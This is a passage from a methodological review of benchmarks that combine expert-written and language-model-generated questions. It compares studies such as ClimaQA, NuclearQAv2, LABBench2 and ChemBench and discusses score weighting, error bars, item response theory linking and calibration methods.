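The broadest review, *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026), covers 71 studies from 24 countries up to February 2026. Most of the studies relied on expert review rather than on people answering the questions. The median difficulty index was 0.67 and the median discrimination 0.28. Both are reasonable for an exam, but they don't show how the questions compare with human-written ones. Error rates ranged from under 1% to 45%. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that language models are useful for drafting questions, but the evidence doesn't yet support using those questions unsupervised in high-stakes exams.

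In some exceptions, the generated questions were harder. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of teaching cases and questions, cites a study by Yapici Coşkun and colleagues in which they were substantially harder than the faculty's. In *LLMs in the Classroom*, students also did worse on the AI-written questions than on their instructor's.

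The studies' findings on time saved are more consistent. In Hong Kong, 100 human-written questions took 96 person-hours, and 100 generated ones took 24.5. Nearly all the saving was in the writing, on which the specialists spent 71 hours and the team using GPT-4o spent 2. Expert review took almost as long for the generated questions (15 hours) as for the human-written ones (17).

### Hard for people, easy for models

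Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, give benchmark designers strong reasons not to use results like these to predict how language models will score on the two kinds of question. They compared 21 models with students on four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known. One set has 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students.

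In the first test, the models received each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it would be for students. On the medical questions, the rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty averaged only 0.13, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.36. The average for school mathematics was higher, at 0.41. Over all four sets, GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.44. The models' estimates tended to agree more with one another than with the students' results.

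In the second test, the models answered the questions themselves. Li and colleagues then estimated each question's difficulty for models with the Rasch model, a standard tool in test design. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers correctly as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The rank correlation between β for the models and difficulty for the students was again only 0.13 on the medical questions, and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other three sets.

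The medical questions that students found hardest were only slightly harder for models. Over 90% of the models answered 75.6% of all the medical questions correctly. Among the third that students found hardest, the figure was 70.4%. Many of these questions may depend on facts that models recall more reliably than students do.

This ceiling explains only part of the low correlation. If nearly every model gets the same three-quarters of the questions right, those questions can hardly be ranked by difficulty. But on a test of English reading, only 35.6% of the questions were answered correctly by over 90% of the models, which leaves much more room for differences, and the correlation with difficulty for students was still just 0.31.

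Asking models to play weaker students doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer the medical questions as a student with a poor grasp of the subject, its score fell from 94.6% to 93.9%. For most models, these instructions changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several roles did help, raising GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to successful role-play.

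A model's difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to its own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder 56% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%. A designer who wants questions that are hard for models therefore has to test them on models, because neither students' scores nor the models' own ratings are a reliable substitute.

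For the same reason, the 9-point gap among doctors in Hong Kong and the 11-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on Quantum-Audit may have different causes. A distractor based on a common student misconception can mislead many students but no models. All of Li and colleagues' questions came from established human exams, and none of the eight medical studies reports how language models score on its two sets. Testing models on those sets would show whether the questions that are easier for people are also easier for models.

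## Benchmarks that combine expert work and generation

Most developers who use both experts and language models divide the work on each question between the two, rather than building separate question sets. Experts may check a model's drafts, write templates for a program to fill in, or supply examples for a model to imitate. Each arrangement saves expert time, and most of the remaining faults are in the part left to the model or program.

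### ClimaQA: scientists check items, then a model learns to check

ClimaQA tests graduate-level climate science. Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues (2024) generated its questions from five textbooks on the bookshelf of a professor of atmospheric physics. Their software picked a random passage of about 2,000 characters, added related passages and gave them all to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model wrote a basic question, then more complex versions that required several steps of reasoning or posed a hypothetical case.

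GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly answered about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions it had written, even when given the passages, often because the question or the answer key was inaccurate. Automatic checks removed suspicious drafts, and climate scientists reviewed the rest. They accepted 245 of 292 multiple-choice items (84%) and 161 of 181 free-form ones (89%). For another 160 items, they chose which word to blank out in a statement written by the model. These 566 items, which the experts validated but did not write, form the "Gold" set.

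Manivannan and colleagues then used the scientists' decisions to train an automatic checker. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the accepted and rejected items to read a question, its answer and the source passage and output "valid" or "invalid". They dropped about half of the items that the model already classified with more than 85% confidence, which focused the training on items where it was less confident. They trained another copy of the model on the experts' choices of which words to blank out. With these tools, the team produced a "Silver" set of 3,000 items, 1,000 of each type, that no person had reviewed.

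The checker raised the share of valid items from about 85% to 95% for multiple choice and from about 90% to 95% for free-form questions. These figures are rough because each test used only about 40 items, of which perhaps half a dozen were invalid. They also don't reflect how many valid items the checker rejects. For example, if 850 of 1,000 drafts are valid and the checker passes 760 of those and 40 faulty ones, the resulting set is 95% valid, but 90 good drafts are lost. That loss matters little unless the checker tends to reject the hard ones.

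The table compares scores on Gold with scores on a sample of 200 Silver items of each type.

| Model | Multiple choice, Gold | Multiple choice, Silver | Fill in the blank, Gold | Fill in the blank, Silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 85.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% | 79.0% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 79.2% | 79.5% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
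| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 75.0% | 43.1% | 38.0% |

Models average almost the same multiple-choice score on Gold (80.2%) and Silver (79.9%). But one model wrote both sets from the same books, so the comparison is between human and automatic checking, not expert and model authorship. It is also too imprecise to show whether the automatic checking is good enough. If 5% of Silver's answer keys were wrong, a model's score would fall by less than 4 points, while the 95% margin of error on the gap between each model's Gold and Silver scores is 7 or 8 points.

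Free-form scores are higher on Silver than on Gold. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's answers score 0.84 for factual accuracy on Silver and 0.76 on Gold. GPT-4o mini does this grading, and a fine-tuned version of it also chose which items to keep in Silver. The fine-tuned version may have kept items whose reference answers were easy for it to confirm. The free-form results also show some self-bias, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the reference answers, beats GPT-4o on shared wording (BLEU) but not on factual accuracy.

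The scientists judged whether items were correct, but a correct item can still test very little climate science. One of the paper's examples asks what is crucial when collecting data for calibration. The correct answer is consistent equipment and procedures, and the wrong options are using different solutions for each data set, changing location often and varying the type of nebuliser. Anyone who remembers school experiments could answer it. A more complex version asks why consistency matters, which gives away the answer to the basic one. Complexity generally made little difference to scores. The five models averaged 82% on basic questions, 78% on those that require reasoning and 81% on hypothetical ones.

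Most of the questions seem to depend on finding a fact. When Mistral 7B could look up passages in the five source books, its multiple-choice score rose from 67.8% to 89.0%, above GPT-4o's score without the books. Passages from 13 other textbooks in the professor's collection did not help it. So the questions are tied closely to a few books, including one on the calculus of variations. Checking by experts makes the questions more accurate, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of sources.

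Silver is also used as training data. Mistral 7B's score on Gold rose to 75.5% after training on Silver. The two sets share their source books and their writer, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with the books or the writer.

### How much experts change

Redpine, a Swedish company whose product lets AI systems search research papers, has published a more detailed account of expert review. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) describes how the company built a set of medical questions to evaluate that product. Claude Opus 5 wrote each question from one paper with the results hidden, so it could not repeat the paper's findings. Each question's answer key lists two to four claims that a good answer must make, each backed by a quotation from the paper.

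The drafts went through several automatic checks before an expert saw them. In one check, Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question three times, once after reading the paper, once after reading a different suitable source, and once from memory. If the answer from memory covered at least half of the answer key, the software flagged the question for the reviewer.

Three experts with doctorates then reviewed the 180 drafts that passed. They left 125 (69%) unchanged, reworded 40 (22%), edited the answer key for 14 (8%) and dropped one.

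Experts may have tried to change some of the 125 unchanged questions, because the company kept the generated version if an edit failed its tests. It accepted an edit to a key only if the three trial answers scored nearly the same as before. For example, the answer from memory could gain no more than 5 points. A reworded question also had to fit the existing key.

These rules stop an expert from making a question trivial by accident, but they also suit the company, because they preserve questions that models can't answer from memory and every question is about a paper in Redpine's library. On the final 179 questions, an AI agent with access to that library stated 80.1% of the required claims, compared with 70.2% for an agent that could only search the web.

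Other experts might have made different edits. When the three reviewers later judged whether answers stated the required claims, their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dorm and Vesterbacka had set a minimum of 0.80 in advance.

The share of drafts that experts reject depends heavily on what happens before the expert review. It was under 1% at Redpine, 16% for ClimaQA's multiple-choice items and 31% in the Scottish medical study, where the experts did the screening themselves. A low rejection rate may reflect good drafts and strict filters, or lenient reviewers.

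It also depends on how thoroughly the experts check, which determines how long the checking takes. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), one expert in machine learning and one in finance solved generated problems themselves, compared their answers with the keys and read the worked solutions. This took about 24 minutes per problem, or 118 hours in all. At that rate, checking 1,000 items would take 400 hours. The reviewers of the generated exam in Hong Kong spent about 9 minutes per question.

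The developers saved time by checking only two samples from each benchmark. One was a random 10% of the problems, which gives an estimate of the overall error rate. The other came from problems where at least one of two strong models gave an answer that differed from the key, since those keys are more likely to be wrong. Checking this second sample finds more errors per hour, but it misses any problem where both models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

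### NuclearQAv2: a different source for each type of question

An earlier benchmark for nuclear engineering, NuclearQA, had only 100 questions. Experts wrote them all, and people graded the answers on a five-level scale. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, built a set of 1,239 questions that a computer can grade. All of them come from one introductory textbook, but the writers differ by type:

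- 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, some from domain experts and some from Meta's Llama 3 70B
- 206 numeric questions from the textbook's exercises
- 283 questions with short written answers, from Llama 3 70B

The researchers instructed Llama to write questions that require knowledge of nuclear engineering, have one clear and concise answer, and make sense without the book. They ruled out trivial questions, such as those about where something appears in the text. If a passage could not yield such a question, the software discarded the output. People then removed incomplete and ambiguous questions.

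Human-written exercises can break the same rules. One asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kg. The answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't state. For fuel enriched to 3%, waste containing 0.2% or 0.3% uranium-235 gives an answer within the 15% scoring tolerance, but waste containing 0.1% does not.

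The team tested nine models, and the table shows five of them. One column applies Frary's correction for guessing to the true-or-false questions. With two options, the correction subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones.

| Model | True or false | True or false, corrected | Numeric | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 59.8% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
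| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 59.2% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | −23.4% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

In Yuchi and colleagues' table, six of the nine models do best on the short-answer questions, though one does so by a very small margin. Yuchi and colleagues write, however, that most models do best on the true-or-false questions. After correction for guessing, all nine models score lowest on the true-or-false questions.

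The four best models all score between 79% and 81% on true-or-false questions from an introductory textbook. These scores are oddly low for leading models and could mean that many answers in the key are wrong or ambiguous. An expert could check this by reviewing the questions on which all four models disagree with the key. Mistral scores 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to parse many of its answers. The short-answer scores are also doubtful, because the code in the paper's appendix uses GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021, to judge whether those answers match the key.

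The paper doesn't report separate scores for the true-or-false questions written by experts and those written by Llama. Comparing the other question types can't isolate the writer's effect, because the format changes along with the writer. There is no sign that Llama 3 70B does much better on its own questions. It ranks seventh of the nine models both on the short-answer questions, which it wrote, and on the textbook's numeric exercises.

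Generating questions gave the field twelve times as many as it had before. But one textbook determines what the benchmark covers, and people still supplied the parts that needed calculation.

### Experts write templates and a program fills them

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tests practical biology research with both template-generated and expert-written questions. For its 400 questions on biological sequences such as DNA, in-house biologists wrote 20 templates, and a program expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences or data.

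Some of these questions have many correct answers. One template requires the model to supply primers, the short DNA strands that mark which stretch of DNA a laboratory reaction will copy. A program simulates the reaction with those primers and checks the result, so free-form answers can be marked without an answer key or a model judge.

Once the template exists, extra variants take almost no work to produce, but a mistake in it affects all 20 variants, or 5% of the sequence questions. Twenty variants also provide less information than 20 unrelated questions. The models' scores varied widely between templates. They were lowest on tasks such as designing primers, which involve finding or changing a specific part of a long sequence, and higher on judging a sequence's overall complexity. The 400 questions therefore cover only 20 skills, though they cover those thoroughly.

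Most of the literature questions needed much more human work. Contractors who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related field wrote questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. They had to make sure that only the intended source contained the answer and that no other source contradicted it. Other contractors and in-house experts then reviewed the questions in several rounds.

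One group of literature questions reuses judgements that experts made for another purpose. Systematic reviews in medicine list the excluded studies and the reasons for excluding them. The team used 100 such reviews to make 150 questions, each asking why a panel of experts excluded a particular study. This method tests expert judgement with little new work from experts, but a model may lose marks for a sound objection that the panel didn't mention.

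The sequence and literature questions test different skills, so comparing their scores can't show whether templates or experts produce harder questions. Scores also depend on how a question presents its data. Models did much better on the sequence tasks when the prompt or an attached file contained the sequence than when they had to find it themselves.

Templates can produce hard questions. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduces ChemIQ, a set of 816 organic chemistry questions generated by software. The questions present molecules as SMILES strings, which describe a molecule's structure in a line of text. In one template, the model must count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. The researchers used three molecules for each path length from 3 to 20 bonds, so they directly controlled one source of difficulty.

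Another template gives two different SMILES strings for the same molecule, and the model must match the atoms in one to those in the other. The program uses only molecules without symmetry, because a symmetrical one would allow several correct answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got 50% to 57% of the ChemIQ questions right at their highest settings, while other models got 3% to 7%.

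This approach gives reliable answer keys and an unlimited supply of new questions, which makes memorised answers less of a problem. But it works only where software can compute or check the answer. Questions about why an unexpected result occurred, or which experiment to run next, usually still need an expert.

### ChemBench: questions from people and databases

ChemBench, a broader chemistry benchmark, separates models much less clearly than ChemIQ. On an earlier version of ChemBench, GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 64%. Runcie and colleagues point out that about 93% of its questions were multiple-choice, so models could often eliminate wrong options instead of working out the chemistry.

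The current version has 2,788 questions, according to *ChemExplain* (2026), a newer chemistry benchmark. Of these, 1,039 are manual and 1,749 are semi-automatic, drawn largely from databases. The semi-automatic questions are closer to LABBench2's templates than to questions a language model extracts from papers.

*Behind the ChemBench Paper*, written by the leader of a research group that built the benchmark, describes the manual work. Everyone in the group collected and reviewed questions daily, and the project took months, although the author had thought it might take weeks. To test human chemists, the group also had to build a website that drew the molecules, because most chemists don't find SMILES strings easy to read.

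Comparing scores on the manual and semi-automatic questions would probably mean comparing topics. Of the earlier version's 2,634 questions, 1,000 were about medicinal chemists' preferences and 675 about toxicity and safety. Their total, 1,675, is close to the number of semi-automatic questions in the current version. Both topics are also well suited to databases, so these questions and the semi-automatic ones are likely to overlap heavily.

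The preference questions ask which of two molecules a medicinal chemist would rather develop. The answer is partly a matter of taste, so a low score on these questions would be weak evidence about whether people or programs write harder chemistry questions. A fairer comparison would use manual and semi-automatic questions on the same topic.

A large block of similar questions can also make differences between models look smaller. If GPT-4o and o1 did equally well on the 1,000 preference questions, their 3-point difference on the whole benchmark would mean a difference of nearly 5 points on the other questions.

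### Models that imitate experts or complete their questions

Expert-written questions can also serve as examples for a model. In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected 147 expert-written questions and answers from US railway-safety documents. They sorted the questions into three styles: applying a rule, responding to a scenario and clarifying a term. GPT-4o then listed the topics in 43 documents and wrote questions on each topic, using up to ten expert questions in one style as examples.

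Organising the examples by style and the output by topic reduced repetition. With ten examples, GPT-4o produced 7,140 distinct questions from about 17,600 requests, compared with 3,658 from a similar number of requests with randomly chosen examples and no list of topics. The first set of questions covered 94% of the documents' topics, and the second covered 73%.

To check whether the questions were useful, the team trained a small search model on them and tested it on the experts' questions. The model ranked the correct passage first in 24.0% of cases before training and 37.0% afterwards, compared with 31.1% after training on questions from the simpler method. The paper describes a test set of 147 questions, but most of its percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 192, so some questions may count more than once. With so few cases, the 6-point advantage over the simpler method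 could be due to chance.

The 147 expert questions served both as examples for generating training questions and as the test. Shahgir and colleagues removed near-copies, but the search model was still trained on questions that imitated the test questions. Keeping some expert questions out of the examples would make the test fairer.

Better search results also don't show that the generated questions are hard or that their answers are correct, and the paper reports no expert check of either. Slight evidence suggests that examples add depth. When GPT-4o classified the questions by Bloom's taxonomy, the mix of levels in those written from examples was similar to that of the experts' questions. About 39% of the questions from MDCure, which uses no examples, required only recall.

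The study gives another reason to distrust automatic quality ratings. Reward models, which predict human preferences, rated generated questions much higher after GPT-4o reworded them to sound more human without changing their content.

Examples show a model how experts write, but a small set may leave out much of what a benchmark should cover. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a written specification of who will use the AI system, what the test should measure, what every item must contain and what should vary between items. Six social workers helped to refine a specification for prompts that ask a chatbot how to discuss classroom problems with teachers.

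Six workers from the same organisation then reviewed five prompts from each of two methods. They consistently found the prompts based on the specification more realistic than those based on a two-sentence description and expert examples. The study is small, and it does not measure correctness because the prompts have no answer key. For a knowledge benchmark, a similar specification could list the topics to cover and the misconceptions that distractors should reflect.

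Experts can also write the question and answer and leave only the distractors to a model. *ChemExplain* cites two systems, AutoConverter and MicroVQA, that convert human-written question-answer pairs into multiple choice. The experts still choose the facts and the correct answers, but they avoid the tedious work of inventing wrong options. However, the options-only tests on MMLU and the Ukrainian judges' exam suggest that generated distractors can make the correct answer easier to spot, so experts still need to check them.

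## Weighting, reporting and testing a two-source benchmark

A benchmark with an expert-written set and a generated set usually has one headline score, so its designers must decide how much each set counts. Methods from statistics and educational testing for calculating error bars, handling related questions and linking tests apply directly. The weighting rule and the crossed experiment below are proposals, since no published benchmark seems to have adopted either.

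### Choosing the weights

Let E be a model's score on the expert-written set, G its score on the generated set, and w the share of the total that comes from the expert-written set. The combined score is

S = wE + (1 − w)G.

Quantum-Audit weights its halves equally. Other weights would change which of its top two models comes first.

| Expert share (w) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Opus's lead in points |
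|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.60 | 89.80 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 88.48 | 88.59 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 84.00 | 83.75 | +0.25 |
| 100% | 78.40 | 77.70 | +0.70 |

Opus leads only if the expert-written share exceeds 0.2/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 22%, and the lead is within the noise at any weight. On the expert-written half, its 0.7-point lead is seven questions out of 1,000. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other wrong. The lead would be significant only if there were no more than about a dozen such questions, and two models from different companies almost certainly differ on more.

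Most of the ranking doesn't depend on the weights. Of the 325 pairs among the 26 models, only nine change order as w varies. The scores depend on the weights much more. A buyer who requires a score of 85% would accept Opus only if the expert share were below 41%.

Counting all the correct answers together also sets a weight implicitly, based on how many items each source has. If a benchmark has 200 expert-written items and 1,800 generated ones, w is 10%. Adding 5,000 easy generated items would then raise every model's score, although no model had improved. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of average scores in general.

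The intended use is a better basis for the weights. If the score is meant to predict how well a model helps researchers with their own problems, the experts' questions should get most of the weight. If people will mainly use the model to look up findings in papers, the extracted questions may be closer to the task. The designers should fix the weights before they see any scores, because afterwards Opus's developer would have a reason to argue for 50% and GPT-5.2 Pro's developer for 10%. They should always publish both subset scores, so that readers can apply other weights.

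Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, show how much the choice of questions matters when models are close. They rescored hundreds of models on half the questions of each of five well-known benchmarks, keeping the questions on which model families of equal ability differed least and preserving the balance of topics and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, but on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs originally within one point of each other did. Random halves with the same balance reversed 11% to 25% of these close pairs, so the shorter test explains only part of the effect. On the fifth benchmark, the selected and random halves each reversed about a third of the close pairs.

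Zheng and Yang conclude that a lead of less than one point needs evidence that it holds when the mix of questions changes. Publishing both subset scores gives readers a simple way to check this. Opus leads on one half and GPT-5.2 Pro on the other, so their ranking depends on the mix.

### Error bars and related questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For Opus, it is 1.30 points on the expert-written half and 0.97 on the extracted half. The halves contain different questions, so the standard error of the 11.2-point gap between the two scores is √(1.30² + 0.97²), or about 1.6 points.

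When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. This gives a smaller standard error if the models tend to do badly on the same questions. Miller also suggests reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in brackets beside each score.

Miller advises developers to include at least 1,000 questions in a new benchmark. That number comes from an example in which two models differ by 3 points and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, but Miller mistakenly reduces it by only a third, so the example needs about 730 questions rather than 969. The example also assumes that researchers know each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model answers each question once, right or wrong, Miller's formula gives about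 3,600 questions.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but questions from one template or passage tend to be easy or hard together. If n items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the items carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent items. With r = 0.5, LABBench2's 400 sequence questions, in groups of 20, are worth about 38. Extra variants hardly help, since even 4,000 questions from the same 20 templates would be worth just under 40. Forty templates with ten variants each would be worth 73.

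The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but Miller's figures for three other benchmarks suggest it is plausible. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to those figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | True standard error ÷ naive one | Implied r | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
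| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |

The short formula assumes that all groups are the same size and equally repetitive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that one shared correlation is only an average when some groups are more repetitive than others. Miller's method, which adds up the errors that questions in each group share, still works in that case. It is therefore best to use the short formula when planning a benchmark and Miller's method when reporting its results.

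Questions extracted from the same paper also form a group, though perhaps a looser one. Quantum-Audit has at most about five per paper. If the correlation between questions from the same paper is 0.1, its 1,000 extracted questions give about as much information as 710 independent ones, and the standard error of Opus's gap rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 points.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Error bars can show that a gap between the two sets is real, but not what caused it. Comparing the sets within each topic, then averaging the gaps with the same topic weights, removes any effect of a different topic mix. Leaving the question-writing models out of the comparison removes self-bias. If that would exclude too many important models, designers can use several models to write questions and label each question with the model that wrote it, so that anyone can rescore a model without its own questions.

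The same people should also answer both kinds of question, mixed together and unlabelled. Giving each person different questions is better than giving everyone the same test. Suppose 43 people, the number in Quantum-Audit's survey, each answer 15 questions of each kind and average about 60%, and question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the medical studies. The standard error of the gap between the two kinds is then about 8 points if everyone gets the same 30 questions, mainly because 15 of each kind are so few, and about 3 points if each person gets a different 30.

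Even with these precautions, the two sets differ both in who chose the facts and in who worded the questions. A crossed experiment can separate the two:

1. Experts pick some facts from a collection of papers, and a model picks others from the same papers.
2. For every fact, an expert and a model each write a question without seeing the other's version.
3. Reviewers who don't know the authors check all the questions by the same rules, and nobody filters them by difficulty.
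4. The test-takers' scores go into four cells, as in this invented example.

| | Expert words the question | Model words the question |
|---|---|---|
| Expert picks the fact | 78% | 81% |
| Model picks the fact | 85% | 90% |

The fully expert-written questions are 12 points harder than the fully generated ones. Model wording raises scores by 3 points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row, or 4 on average. The model's choice of facts raises them by 7 points in the first column and 9 in the second, or 8 on average. Two-thirds of the gap comes from the choice of facts and one-third from the wording. An options-only test on each cell would show whether the distractors explain the effect of wording.

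The experiment needs about 900 independent items in each of two cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 80% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates this number from the two expected scores. Each average effect in the table draws on all four cells, so detecting an average effect of 5 points takes only about 450 items per cell. Detecting a 5-point difference between the rows in the effect of wording takes about 1,800 items per cell.

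These numbers are for a single model. Averaging over many models removes some of the luck in individual answers. If item difficulty for models also had a standard deviation of 20 points, 250 items would be enough to compare two cells. The real standard deviation is probably higher, because models often all succeed or all fail on the same item.

With 450 items in each cell, the experts would have to write 900 questions. At the Hong Kong study's rate of 0.96 person-hours per question, this would take about 860 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment. A benchmark team that already plans to write 1,000 expert questions could run it with little extra work.

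### Linking two sets with item response theory

Sometimes the models to be compared have answered different questions. For example, a laboratory may have tested older models on the expert-written set and newer ones only on the generated set. Item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, can put both groups on one scale. Li, Tang and colleagues use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

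c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a its discrimination, and c the chance that a very weak model answers it correctly. In the Rasch model, a is 1 and c is 0.

The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparing two separately fitted scales therefore requires something common to both, such as shared items, called anchors.

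Suppose 50 anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the scale for the expert-written set and −0.3 on the scale for the generated set. Adding 0.7 to every value on the second scale aligns it with the first. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the second scale has an ability of 1.7 on the first. Under the Rasch model, that model has a 62% chance of correctly answering an expert-written item of difficulty 1.2, even if it has never been tested on that set.

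*Rating the Raters* (2026) does the same with a single anchor to compare how people and language models rate online comments. Using only one anchor is risky because anything odd about it shifts the whole scale.

If the same models answer both sets, the sets can be linked through the models' results and need no items in common. Li, Tang and colleagues split large benchmarks into subsets, fitted each one separately and then aligned them by the average and spread of the models' results. Quantum-Audit's halves could be linked this way, since all 26 models answered both, but linking them would hardly change the ranking. According to Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025), Rasch abilities are practically identical to ordinary leaderboard scores when every model takes the same test.

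Linking is more useful when a benchmark keeps growing. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues add benchmarks to a collection one at a time. They fit each new one while holding the anchors from earlier ones fixed, so old and new results stay comparable. With 100 anchors per benchmark, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points on average. On a collection of six benchmarks, their predicted rankings correlated at 0.94 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.91 when they averaged 100 random questions. With 25 questions the figures were 0.88 and 0.82, and with 200 they were 0.97 and 0.96, so the method helps most when there are few questions.

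Habba and colleagues needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on that collection, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Quantum-Audit's 26 models may therefore be too few. An error of 2 to 3 points is also larger than the differences between its leading models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only total scores. It uses 1,324 published scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expert-written and model-extracted questions in a two-source benchmark could be entered as two separate benchmarks. However, the method describes each model with a single ability, which hides specialisation. For instance, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

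A single ability score would be equally misleading if the expert-written questions required a kind of reasoning that the extracted ones didn't. Linking can show how much harder one set is, but it can't show that both measure the same construct. Anchor items should therefore come from both sources. The designers should also check whether some models do better on one source's items than their overall ability predicts.

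Small samples can make these methods fail badly. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, gave 22 questions written by GPT-4o to 45 students. All the students gave the same answer to five of the questions, which left 17 to analyse. The paper reports an average discrimination of 0.75 and concludes that the questions can match human-written ones. But ten of the 17 values in its table are negative, and the average is about −0.13. The estimated difficulties run from −45 to 9, on a scale where most abilities lie between −3 and 3. Wróblewska and colleagues also fitted the students' answers and their star ratings of the questions on the same scale, so the ability estimates may partly reflect how generously students rated the questions.

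### Can a small expert set calibrate a large generated one?

One objection to giving expert-written items a large weight is that few fields can produce enough of them. A thousand would take about 960 hours at the Hong Kong rate. One answer is to use a small expert-written set to correct the scores from a large generated one. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, 2024) describes the general method, called prediction-powered inference. Researchers use a small amount of human data to estimate the bias in the AI-made data, then subtract that bias from results on the large AI-made set.

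The method doesn't transfer directly to benchmark questions. Boyeau's AI-made data are labels, so people can label some of the same examples and measure the bias on each one. Two sets of unrelated questions can't be paired this way. If a model scores G on the generated questions and E on the smaller expert-written set, subtracting the gap G − E from G just gives E, with all the uncertainty of the smaller set, so the generated questions contribute nothing to the estimate.

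Generated questions do help if each expert-written question has a generated partner on the same fact. If a model's results on the two versions have correlation r, then with a very large generated set and the best correction, n expert-written questions give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) would alone. For 200 expert-written questions, that is equivalent to 267 at r = 0.5 and 556 at r = 0.8. Nobody seems to have measured r for such pairs, but the crossed experiment would provide it.

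Experience with other models can also help. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses past cases with both real and synthetic results to correct new results from synthetic data. The range of gaps between real and synthetic results in those cases shows how far off the new result may be. The method's guarantee holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that nothing sets it apart from them in advance.

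Quantum-Audit shows how much this method depends on that condition. Suppose a new model scores 92% on the extracted half, and nobody has tested it on the expert-written half. With 26 earlier models, the smallest and largest gaps between their scores on the two halves set the ends of a 90% interval for the new model's expert-written score. That interval is 73.4% to 81.7% if the gaps are measured in points, and about 82.0% to 86.3% if they are measured in log-odds.

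The two intervals don't overlap. The largest gaps in points come from weak models, which are a poor guide to a model that scores 92%. Tan and Zrnic's method can give more weight to similar past cases, but Quantum-Audit has few models near that score. A 95% interval would need at least 39 earlier models, no matter how similar they were.

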